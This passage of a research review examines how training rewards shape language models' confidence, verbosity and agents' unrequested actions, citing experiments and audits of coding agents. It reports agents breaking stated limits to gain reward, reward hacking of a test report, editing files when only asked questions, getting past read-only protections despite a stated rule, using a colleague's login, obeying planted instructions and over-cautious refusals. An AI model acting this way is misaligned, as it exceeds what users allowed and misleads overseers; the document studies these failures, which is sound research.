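| Right answers dropped when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

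Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The separation score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

At λ = 8, the policy's stated confidence averaged 84 percent, but it was right only 41 percent of the time. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user, showed no significant trend (last row).

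The researchers attribute the change to reward models' preference for confident text. In work they cite, reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it stated higher confidence. Hedges also add tokens, so under a length penalty, a policy that drops "I'm not certain, but" is rewarded for both confidence and brevity. The researchers did not directly test whether this preference drove the change. The preference explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, since dropping a hedge doesn't change the model's answer.

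The experiment shows harm from a strong length penalty more clearly than harm from removing a length bias. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer. At λ = 8, answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's, so the penalty removed more than the reward had added. At λ = 4, answers returned roughly to their original length and accuracy fell by 4 points, which is within the margin of error. Even at λ = 8, the four runs varied widely, and the 95 percent interval for accuracy is 29 to 52 percent. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

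Miao and colleagues (2025) saw a different side effect when they applied a length penalty of the same form to three larger models with PPO. Late in training the policies became worse again, this time by refusing requests out of excessive caution. The paper supports this with examples, not a measured comparison.

### Why a fixed test set can't detect this

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. But a policy in training writes new answers, which depend partly on the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always show whether a repair removed a bias or shifted it elsewhere, no matter how many features the set covers, and even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

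The proof uses a small example in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, and only quality has value. The original reward adds up all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but length may correlate with confidence or quality in the answers a starting model writes.

When features follow bell curves, a reward for length also raises whatever tends to accompany length. The rise equals the feature's covariance with length, a measure of how strongly the two vary together, divided by β. Removing the reward for length removes that rise. With β = 1, four starting models give four different results:

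| In the starting model, longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | +0.5 | Cure |
| Worse and more confident | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| Slightly better and more confident | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| Better | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in their policies. They have the same reward, repair and test answers, so every possible test score is the same.

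The example also shows how broadly the paper defines substitution. The third row counts even though confidence falls after the repair, because the definition includes any shift in an irrelevant feature, up or down, as long as quality doesn't improve. A repair that made a policy better and less overconfident would therefore fall in the second row and not count as a clean cure.

Developers can get around the proof if they know β and the test answers come from the starting model. They can then estimate what the trained policy would write by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model almost never produces.

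Fixed tests are still useful for rough comparisons. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels and then trained a policy on each. With PPO, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.61. That correlation is strong enough to screen out bad reward models but too weak to show that a particular correction worked.

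Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the calibration method on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. One Skywork model went from a slight preference for longer answers (+0.09) to a clear preference for shorter ones (−0.23).

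On grade-school mathematics, the calibrated models favored longer answers instead, and one model's choices were correct 67.9 percent of the time, down from 71.5. The effects on length-controlled win rates were small, with the rates within two points of an even split. The re-test left the strength of Huang and colleagues' correction at its default setting, so tuning it might have helped.

### What to measure instead

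Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair by examining what policies write after training. Using at least two unrelated starting models, a developer would use the original and the repaired reward model either to train a policy briefly or to pick the best of many samples, then compare correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the repair, because shrinking all the scores has the same effect as raising β.

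If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the same correction. If a half-strength version improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is removing something useful.

The list includes sycophancy because it can vary with length. The researchers analyzed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the writer's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and posts, perhaps because disagreement takes more explaining. This doesn't show that shortening answers makes models more agreeable. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, those verdicts had no reliable relation to length.

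The researchers surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with all the evidence they ask for. Five made policies worse in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own re-tests. Another twelve improved policies by some measure, but their studies didn't check enough other features to rule out substitution. Studies of the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the repair's effect on a policy's quality. No study measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that shifted in the Llama experiment.

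Missing evidence doesn't show that a correction failed, and the standard is hard to meet. It requires a list of every feature that shouldn't matter and a measure of true quality, which nobody has for open-ended requests. The researchers acknowledge that even a passing result would mean only "no substitution within the measured panel". Still, the 30 include ODIN, calibration, adjustment by question and the rewritten pairs. There is good evidence that these four shorten answers, but little evidence that they made nothing else worse.

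### Questions that need long answers

Many corrections are designed to remove all correlation between reward and length, which is right only if longer answers are no better on average. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it is often false. When a question calls for a long answer, a good reward model should usually score the longer one higher.

Bu and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this and found that both balanced comparisons and ODIN more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where people had favored the longer answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) found a related problem when they gave less weight to comparisons that seemed to produce superficial preferences. Some of those comparisons had favored a long, helpful reply over a short refusal. The retrained reward model's accuracy on one set of harmless requests fell by 44 points because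 it now tended to score the refusal higher.

An average correlation of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. A reward model might score padding too high on simple factual questions and detail too low on difficult ones. The better target is a bonus that matches how much the extra text improves the answer to each question. The bonus would be zero for a question about the year the Suez Canal opened and positive for one about how a canal lock works. Bu and colleagues' adjustable weight is a step toward this, but the reward model learns the weight from people's comparisons, so it will preserve any preference they show for padding on some kinds of questions.

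## Experiments that train agents to complete tasks

Researchers can test whether a reward causes unrequested action much as they test for verbosity, by training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing what the copies do. Most of these experiments date from the second half of 2026. Shen's is the most direct. It uses the environments described earlier, where the best run that breaks a stated limit scores higher than any run that stays within it.

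### A reward for work done

Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the API task, the agent completes computing jobs and can exceed its stated allowance of requests to an outside service. The reward rises with the value of the jobs completed.

Each task came in two versions with the same jobs, deadline and scoring, but one had a narrow limit on requests and the other a wide one. Shen compared the untrained model with a policy trained on the task reward alone and a policy trained on the same reward minus 1 for any run that broke a limit. Each policy made 48 attempts at each version, spread over 24 tasks. In the table, a profitable violation is a run that broke the limit and scored higher than any compliant run could. Work is measured on a scale where 1 means all the jobs were done.

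| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Narrow: profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Narrow: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Narrow: work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Wide: used the extra allowance lawfully | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Wide: work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

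All three policies reached the task's minimum goal in every narrow attempt, so the policy trained on the task reward alone didn't need to break the limit to finish. It broke the limit to do more of the user's work than the user had allowed, which is unrequested action. Because the two trained policies differed only in the penalty, the reward probably caused the difference between them.

The same training also made the agent better at its job. With a wide allowance, its work score rose from 0.834 to 0.999 and it broke no limits, so a developer who tested it only with that allowance would have seen nothing wrong.

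The penalty reduced work under the wide allowance by only 0.034. In one pair of runs, the policy trained with the penalty made 9 requests under the narrow allowance and 17 under the wide one, and both runs were compliant. The policy had evidently learned to follow the stated allowance rather than just make fewer requests.

Training on the task reward also produced violations on tasks where the untrained model had none. On nine of the API tasks, the untrained model stayed within the limit in all 36 attempts, but the trained policy broke it in 32 of 36. Training can only reinforce behavior that the policy samples, so the model must have broken limits at some point during training. It may have done so on other tasks, and the behavior may then have generalized to these nine.

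Another of Shen's tasks, in which the agent repairs software and publishes a test report, had a reward that was easier to exploit because it depended on the report. Training pushed the reported score close to its maximum, while the actual repair work under wide permission fell from 0.926 to 0.208. This is reward hacking, and a more accurate measure of the repairs would address it. The API reward already measured the work accurately, so better measurement would not have prevented the overreach in that task.

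### How many conflicts it takes

Ordinary training data presumably contains few tasks in which breaking a limit earns more reward. Shen therefore trained two policies on the same 64 underlying tasks, one with this conflict in every task and the other with it in a quarter of them. After equal training, the rate of violations that increased reward on the API task was 81.3 percent for the first policy and 18.8 percent for the second. The second rate is not far above the 12.5 percent measured before training.

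With longer training, the gap disappeared, so the ordinary tasks in the mixture had delayed the habit but not prevented it. After 128 updates on the mixture with 25 percent conflicts, the policy committed profitable violations in 97.9 percent of API attempts and in 83.3 percent of attempts at a related task about spending a budget. That run used 256 tasks, so about 64 conflicts were enough to produce the habit. Policies trained with about 50 and 100 percent conflicts both ended at 95.8 percent on the API task, but their runs had different lengths, so the small differences mean little.

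How often such conflicts occur in commercial training is unknown, but Abrich's audit found gaps in environments people train on. Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the one whose checker misses a duplicate payment request. This problem is weaker than Shen's conflicts because the checker only ignores the duplicate. Abrich repaired the two faulty task templates by adding just one check to each, on the number of new records. The new checks rejected all six duplicates and passed every correct run, but Abrich tested them on recorded runs and did not train a model with them.

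### Transfer to new tasks

The habits carried over to new tasks of the same type. On 24 new API tasks with varied allowances and wording, Shen counted profitable violations in 10 of 288 attempts by the untrained model, 135 by the policy trained on the task reward alone and 1 by the policy trained with the penalty. When Shen added a rule absent from training, which gave each account its own limit, the counts were 15, 75 and 3 out of 96.

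The effects transferred less consistently to other kinds of work. Shen gave the same policies tasks in which they had to publish software with up-to-date test evidence and approval, while the owner changed the requirements partway through. All three policies completed the work. The untrained model finished without a violation in 67.2 percent of attempts, the policy trained on the task reward in 53.1 percent, and the policy trained with the penalty in 89.1 percent. In a harder version that also changed which outside services the agent could use, the figures were 42.2, 45.3 and 56.3 percent. Training on the task reward did no measurable harm in that version, and the penalty helped less.

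The penalty also worked less well once a policy had learned to break the limit. When Shen continued training a policy already trained on the task reward, it still broke the limit in 34 of 48 API attempts with the penalty added, compared with 44 of 48 without it. The policy trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in only 4 of 48, though on a different set of test tasks.

These results come from one small model, with one trained policy for each condition, in environments that Shen built so that breaking a limit could raise the reward. They show how training affects behavior in that situation but provide little evidence of how often it arises in practice. Shen suggests that larger models may start out safer but could also learn subtler violations. Shen did not test whether the increase in violations grows with model size, for lack of the computing power to run matched comparisons.

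Feedback on completed tasks can have a related effect without changing the model's weights. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), an agent stored lessons from its experience as written skills. In twelve episodes, the user authorized it to create a file, then thanked it for doing so or criticized it for failing to. The researchers then asked it to summarize 40 documents, each containing a planted instruction to create a file. It carried out 16 of the instructions, but none when run without the stored skills. Obeying a planted instruction is a different problem from overreach in the user's own task. Still, the agent had learned from the praise to create files, but not to check who was asking for them.

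### When checking costs reward

Shen's tasks stated the agent's limits in the instructions, but in *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the agent has to discover them. The request is harmless, but in roughly one episode in ten a hidden fact makes the obvious action damaging or unauthorized. The agent can find this out by running a check or asking for permission, each of which slightly reduces its reward.

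They trained three models with GRPO on SafeTask, a set of business tasks they wrote, and on CAPE-Bench, in which a hidden fact determines whether the requested action breaks a rule. The table shows how often the agent caused harm, as a share of the episodes that had a hidden hazard. It includes only the runs where the comparison is complete.

| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties × 8 | TAP |
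|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | – | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | – | 27.9% |

Training with GRPO made every model tested more harmful, even though the reward penalized harm. Making the penalties eight times as large barely helped. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group.

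Suppose that in a group of eight runs, seven act directly and earn 1.0 each, while one checks first and earns 0.8. If nothing goes wrong, GRPO gives the careful run an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. If one of the seven direct runs instead causes harm and earns −0.5, its advantage is −2.62, so training discourages it about as strongly as it discouraged the careful run in the harmless group. Making the penalty eight times as large, so that the harmful run earns −4, barely changes its advantage, which becomes −2.64. With this larger penalty, the careful run has an advantage of +0.27. But if one direct run in ten causes harm, nothing goes wrong in 48 percent of such groups, and training discourages checking in those groups more than it encourages it in the rest.

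TAP changes the weight of each run within a group, increasing it exponentially as the run's reward falls, so the worst runs dominate the update. On CAPE-Bench, the Qwen model trained with TAP asked for permission in almost every episode. It also completed 94.9 percent of the harmless tasks, compared with 85.9 percent for the model trained with GRPO.

The experiment also bears on penalizing each unit of output. Such a penalty discourages padding, but it also discourages an agent from asking the question or making the check that would have revealed a limit. The direct evidence for this is incomplete because Dong and colleagues did not train a policy that could make checks without a penalty. Models trained only to finish tasks might have stopped checking even then.

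### Penalties for single actions and the inaction trap

Shen subtracted the penalty from the score of the whole run, so GRPO applied it to every token, including those of harmless commands. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) attaches the penalty to the action that broke the rule. A program checks each action against fixed rules as the agent takes it. If a command breaks a rule, for example by deleting a whole directory tree, the penalty makes that command's tokens less likely. A required step, such as reading a file before changing it, can earn a small credit. The method keeps the reward for finishing the task and normalizes it separately so that neither signal overwhelms the other.

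They tested the penalty on TerminalBench, in which an agent solves tasks by typing commands on a real computer system, and did five training runs for each reward. The policies trained on the outcome alone took 3.71 harmful actions per episode, while those trained with the penalty took 0.66. Success rates were low, at 12.2 percent without the penalty and 9.7 percent with it, and the difference is within the variation between runs. The penalized policies also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 for the others, so they had not simply become passive.

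The comparison shows that the penalty reduced harmful actions, but without the untrained model it can't show whether the outcome reward had produced them. Success was so rare that many groups must have contained only failures. In those groups, the outcome provides no training signal for GRPO, while the penalty still does because some failed runs break more rules than others. Training on the outcome alone may therefore have left many of the model's original habits in place.

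Li and Shi also built simpler administration and customer service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Policies trained on the outcome alone learned the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. The full method, which combined the penalty with credits and a few scripted demonstrations, raised the share of episodes without violations to nearly 100 percent while keeping success high. Without the credits and demonstrations, the results were unreliable.

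If training penalizes an agent for violations and never rewards it, the highest possible score is zero, and the agent can get it every time by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They demonstrated it with a 30-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. When they penalized steps that caused errors and gave no rewards, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this in only one of three runs.

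Rewarding the outcome is necessary, but it may not be enough when success is rare. Suppose an attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, which earns a reward of 1, and a 30 percent chance of breaking a rule, which brings a penalty of 0.1. The average reward for trying is then 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, slightly less than for doing nothing. The penalty has to be small compared with the reward the agent can realistically earn, or the agent needs to see some successful examples first.

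The choice of rules matters too. On a test with airline customers, Li and Shi penalized general faults such as acting without confirmation, and within a few training steps the model stopped making the risky calls at all. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy avoided this collapse but on average did no better than the outcome reward alone. A rule can establish that a change to a booking is permitted, but not that it is the one the customer wants.

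Using a model to detect violations did not work as a substitute for fixed rules. In one comparison, Li and Shi had the model being trained judge its own actions. The model caught every violation but also flagged some actions that were not violations. Policies trained on its judgments committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for policies trained on the fixed rule.

### A reward with explicit charges

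Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, put a price on each form of overreach. Least privilege is an old principle of computer security under which a program should have only the access its present job requires. Their reward is

$$R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H - 0.20P - 0.05U - 0.75B - 0.05F_u - 0.12F_r.$$

The positive terms reward success (*S*), gathering the evidence the task requires (*E*) and correctly handing a problem to a human (*H*). *P* measures authority beyond what the task needs, *U* measures unnecessary or repeated actions, and *B* measures the severity of attempts that the system blocked. The last two terms cover malformed commands and forbidden reads.

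To calculate *P*, the researchers rate each action from 0 to 1 on six scales, including whether it changes data, reaches external systems or accesses secrets. They take the highest rating on each scale across the run and subtract the level the task requires, so actions within that level add nothing to *P*. For example, editing a file counts as excess if the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, but not if the task is to apply the fix.

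A run that succeeds with full evidence earns 0.80. With a *P* of 0.5, it earns 0.70, far above the 0.20 for a run that gathers the evidence and then fails. These weights discourage inaction, but they also reward moderate overreach if the agent can't otherwise finish. Attempts at blocked actions can lower the reward much more, by up to 0.75.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of episodes that ended in success without overreach rose from 64.36 to 98.48 percent, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. Overreach was uncommon to begin with, so most of the improvement must have come from finishing more tasks properly. They didn't train a policy without the penalties, so the study can't show how much the penalties contributed. The published figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run reached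 97.63 percent and the other two about 86 percent.

ToolPrivBench, an outside benchmark, tests whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. The trained model did so in 45.0 percent of scenarios and the untrained model in 45.2 percent. With a reminder about privileges in the prompt, the rates were 37.9 percent for the trained model and 41.2 percent for the untrained one. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modeled on this kind of test, lowered the trained model's rate without the reminder to 38.05 percent. The model's restraint seems to have depended heavily on the types of tasks in its training.

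### Rewards that cover a whole conversation

Lists of permitted actions don't help when the request is unclear, because the agent still has to guess or ask. As with Anna's number, asking improves the agent's score only if the scoring covers what happens after the user replies. People who compare single responses may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that leaves the task unfinished.

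In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) waited to compare a model's candidate responses until the conversation had continued. They used factual questions to which different people expected different answers. After each candidate clarifying question, a simulated user replied, the model answered, and the researchers checked whether the answer was the one that user wanted. Suppose three of five users mean one thing by "football" and two mean another. A direct answer satisfies at most three of them, while a good clarifying question can satisfy all five. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

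They then trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these comparisons, using DPO. The model based on Llama 2 asked a question 12 percent of the time after imitation training and 56 percent of the time after DPO. The rate rose from 40 to 57 percent for Llama 3 and from 43 to 61 percent for Gemma. The score for matching users' expected answers rose by 0.9 to 4.3 points.

The extra questions were not well targeted. The Llama 2 model's decisions to ask or answer agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent if it had asked equally often at random. It was better at identifying when its direct answer to a clear question would be right, at 61.9 percent compared with 55.4 percent at random.

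A separate comparison isolated the effect of the labels more cleanly. The researchers took models that always ask a question and trained them on the same candidate questions, ranked either by an ordinary reward model or by the answers that followed. Models trained with the second ranking scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher, so ranking by later answers taught them to ask better questions. The study has no matching comparison for how often models ask, and it didn't measure response length.

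Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did measure length. They score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, then rating the result. The rating of a conversation *t* is

$$R(t) = R_{\text{task}}(t) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\,1] + R_{\text{judge}}(t),$$

where the first term measures success at the user's task, the second charges for the tokens the user has to read and write, and the third is a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. A question now costs a few tokens but can save a long wrong answer later. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, with another model playing the user. The table compares the original model with the version trained by DPO during live simulation.

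| Task | Tokens per conversation | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | 2,490 → 2,000 | 32.2 → 36.8 |
| Programming | 1,590 → 1,310 | 9.3 → 13.0 |
| Mathematics | 3,400 → 2,370 | 11.0 → 16.5 |

The model wrote 18 to 30 percent less and scored better, so by these measures users lost nothing they needed. The total doesn't show whether individual replies got shorter or users had fewer mistakes to correct. The token penalty alone might also explain the reduction. But on the writing task, the researchers tested the same reward, including the penalty, without simulating later turns. This led to longer conversations and worse documents than the version with simulation.

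One example from the programming task shows both verbosity and unrequested action. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. The trained model asks about the details first. When Wu and colleagues scored the two replies with a judge of immediate helpfulness, the longer one with the unrequested steps scored higher. The reward that accounted for later turns in the conversation was much higher for the question.

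The trained model also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3 percent for the original model. But it answered only 72.3 percent of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4 percent. In a study with 201 people writing documents, users of the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and finished 10.4 percent sooner than users of the original. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

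### Words and actions under the same reward

None of these experiments measures both verbosity and unrequested action as the reward changes. Wu and colleagues counted tokens and questions, but their model could only talk and write code, so it had no files or accounts where it could act without being asked. Shen and Li and Shi measured violations but didn't report whether the agents' messages became wordier.

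Code repair is the task closest to this report's subject, because an unnecessary edit is both extra text and an unrequested change. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in working programs, so that they knew the smallest correct repair. They measured how much more of the code a model changed than that repair required. If the smallest repair changes 1 token in a 100-token function and the model's repair changes 21, the excess is 0.20. Three experienced programmers also compared pairs of repairs. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the one with the smaller excess about 95 percent of the time.

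Imitation training taught models to make small repairs only for the types of bugs they had seen. A model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 78.2 percent of bugs of new types, with an average excess of 0.050 and no decline in general programming ability. *CROCODIL* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning halved the size of edits by a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which prompt instructions could not do consistently. Training can therefore reduce this combined form of excess. Neither measure counts long explanations around the code or changes to other files.

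The same reward might affect verbosity and unrequested action differently. A penalty for every token should shorten an agent's reports, but Dong and colleagues' results suggest that it could also discourage the agent from asking permission. An experiment could test this by training the same model on the same tasks with and without the penalty, then counting the unneeded words in each version's reports and the unrequested changes each version made.

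## Tests of finished agents

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial agent with a different reward, but they can give it harmless tasks and count how often it goes beyond what it was asked to do. They can also change the request, the stated limits or the harness while keeping the model the same. Several teams did this in 2026 with agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### Bugs that no longer exist

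An agent's mandate is easiest to judge when the code needs no change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that no longer existed. Real projects receive many such reports. According to earlier work the researchers cite, duplicates can account for up to 49 percent of bug reports.

Their benchmark, FixedBench, uses real bugs in Python software, each with a known correct fix that the researchers applied before the agent started. Any change to the program's code counted as a failure, though the agent could edit comments, documentation and tests. The agent could run the software, and the version history showed the fix as the latest change. Even so, the five models made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of tasks.

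The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models changed code that was already correct.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

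Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was gone in 68 percent of runs when given only the bug report, and in about 80 percent when also told to reproduce the bug before fixing it. It made needless edits equally often in both cases. When the instruction also allowed it to stop, it recognized the fix at about the same rate (81 percent) but made far fewer needless edits. To avoid these edits, the agent evidently needed both to recognize the fix and to be told that stopping would count as success.

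Permission to stop didn't prevent the models from fixing real bugs, but it made them more likely to leave a faulty earlier fix unchanged. The researchers tested this on 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug. Given only the report, Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code unchanged in 70.7 percent of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. With permission to stop, the figures rose to 81.3 and 93.6 percent.

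The needless edits, which Gloaguen and colleagues call an action bias, seem to come partly from the models' poor judgment of whether a fix works. The agents left seven in ten faulty fixes alone, which they would not do if they simply preferred acting. Clearer evidence helped somewhat. When the researchers added a test for the fixed bug, the rate of needless edits fell to about 27 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 30 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. When they instead removed the version history and left the agent to set up the software itself, the rates rose to 50 and 47.5 percent.

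### Questions that agents treat as requests

A programmer who asks "why is this slow?" also isn't asking for a change. To test how models respond to such questions, Lim and Neo ran what they call continuation audits. They took 100 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code and cut each one off partway through. Another model, the auditor, then wrote the programmer's next messages and made up the computer's responses, for up to three exchanges. A judge model scored only what the tested model did after the cut. They ran 900 audits in total, across three scenarios and three tested models.

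The real history made the tests hard to recognize. When a judge compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42 percent of the time, about as often as the original sessions (43 percent). It picked conversations that an auditor wrote from scratch 29 percent of the time. A model said it might be in a test in only 5 of the 900 audits.

In one scenario, every message from the programmer was a "how" or "why" question. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one audit, the programmer asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a certain way of handling failures and whether that would create a duplicate task. The model agreed there was a problem and edited three files. When the programmer asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a feature was, it built the feature.

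These counts include the kind of edits to comments and documents that the human annotator rejected. The annotator and the judge agreed only weakly across the ten verdicts checked, with a Cohen's κ of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After weighting the sample to match the full set of audits, the researchers estimate that the annotator would uphold about 55 percent of the cases the judge flagged. If that share held for every model, the rates would fall to about 17 percent for Kimi K3, 8 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

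Ten cases are too few to correct the count precisely. Lim and Neo keep the strict count because their rule covers any edit, and a user who only asked a question might well object to a rewritten design document. Still, many of the flagged edits may be ones most programmers would ignore.

The average severity was low. A second judge rated how far each model had exceeded its mandate and how serious the consequences were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores across all three scenarios were 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about 70 percent of audits received the lowest score. The results depended more on the scenario than on the model. In one of the other scenarios, where the models could access a colleague's login details, they used them in only 1 to 6 of 100 audits.

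The judge is from the same model family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have affected that model's scores. All three models were continuing sessions that a Claude model had started, and they might act differently in sessions they had handled from the start.

### Stating the limits

In Lim and Neo's remaining scenario, the task required a change to a file that the computer reported as read-only. The models tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. These rates are hard to interpret because an agent could reasonably assume the error was a fault that the user would want fixed.

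The researchers therefore repeated the audits with a project rule that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule. Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 audits. In at least one of those, it had acknowledged the rule in its reasoning, so a misunderstanding can't explain that case.

Qu and colleagues measured the effect of stated limits over a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, has 500 scenarios like the folder-tidying task, covering 24 types of overreach. Each scenario lists forbidden outcomes, such as the loss of the old password file. A program checks the agent's commands and the files it leaves behind, and classifies the run as overeager if it finds any forbidden outcome, whether or not the agent finished the task.

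The researchers accepted a scenario only if a cautious script caused fewer forbidden outcomes in it than a reckless one, so that every scenario could distinguish restraint from excess. They then made about 7,500 runs with 15 combinations of harness and model.

Two people also labeled a sample of 50 runs. They agreed with the program on 19 of the 25 runs it had flagged and found no overeager runs it had missed. The researchers traced the false alarms to a faulty check in one type of scenario.

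To isolate the effect of stated limits, the researchers used a pilot set of 76 scenarios. Each had two versions, which differed only in whether the request included a passage setting out what the agent was allowed to do. The table shows the share of overeager runs in Claude Code, which can run models from other companies.

| Model in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits omitted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
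| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A benchmark that states the limits in every request would therefore understate how much these agents overreach when users don't state them, and it would have detected no overreach by GLM-4.6.

The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varies the phrasing, the number of distracting files and other features. GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4 percent of the scenarios without stated limits and 11.8 percent of those with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the added variation and treat the pilot result as an upper bound.

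Random variation alone would make the measured effect less precise but would not reduce its average size, so the pilot scenarios were probably unusually sensitive to stated limits. The pilot results were also less stable. MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager in 21.1 percent of the requests without limits in one version of the pilot and 6.6 percent in another. The pilot and the read-only file both suggest that stating a limit helps, but neither shows how much it would help with an ordinary request.

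### Vague requests

A request can also leave out what the user wants changed, as with Anna's two phone numbers. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 tasks that involve operating software systems, such as deleting an old branch (a parallel version of the code) or restarting a service. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behavior of a tool.

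Each request has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify its target (four levels) and whether the action affects a contained or a shared system (two levels). For example, the clearest version of a request names the exact branch to delete, while the vaguest might identify it only as "the old one" when several branches fit. The correct action is the same in every version of a request. A program compares the system before and after the run to check whether the agent changed the intended object, a wrong one, or more than the task needed.

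Vague targets were the most harmful. With an exact target, agents acted in 70.9 percent of runs, and 67.9 percent of those actions were correct and no broader than necessary. With the vaguest target, they still acted in 59.5 percent of runs, but only 8.6 percent of those actions were correct and no broader than necessary, and 75.1 percent affected a wrong object. Vagueness about the action was less harmful, perhaps because an agent can often infer the action once it knows the object.

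Across all versions, agents that acted chose a wrong object or made an unnecessarily broad change in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, depending on the combination of harness and model. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent asked, refused or only described a plan, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. Both ranges average over requests that the researchers had deliberately made vague.

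Of the model and harness combinations tested, DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness would rank first if only correct completions counted, but it also overreached most often. It performed the right action and nothing more in 36.8 percent of runs, overreached in 46.3 percent, and asked a question in only 1.7 percent.

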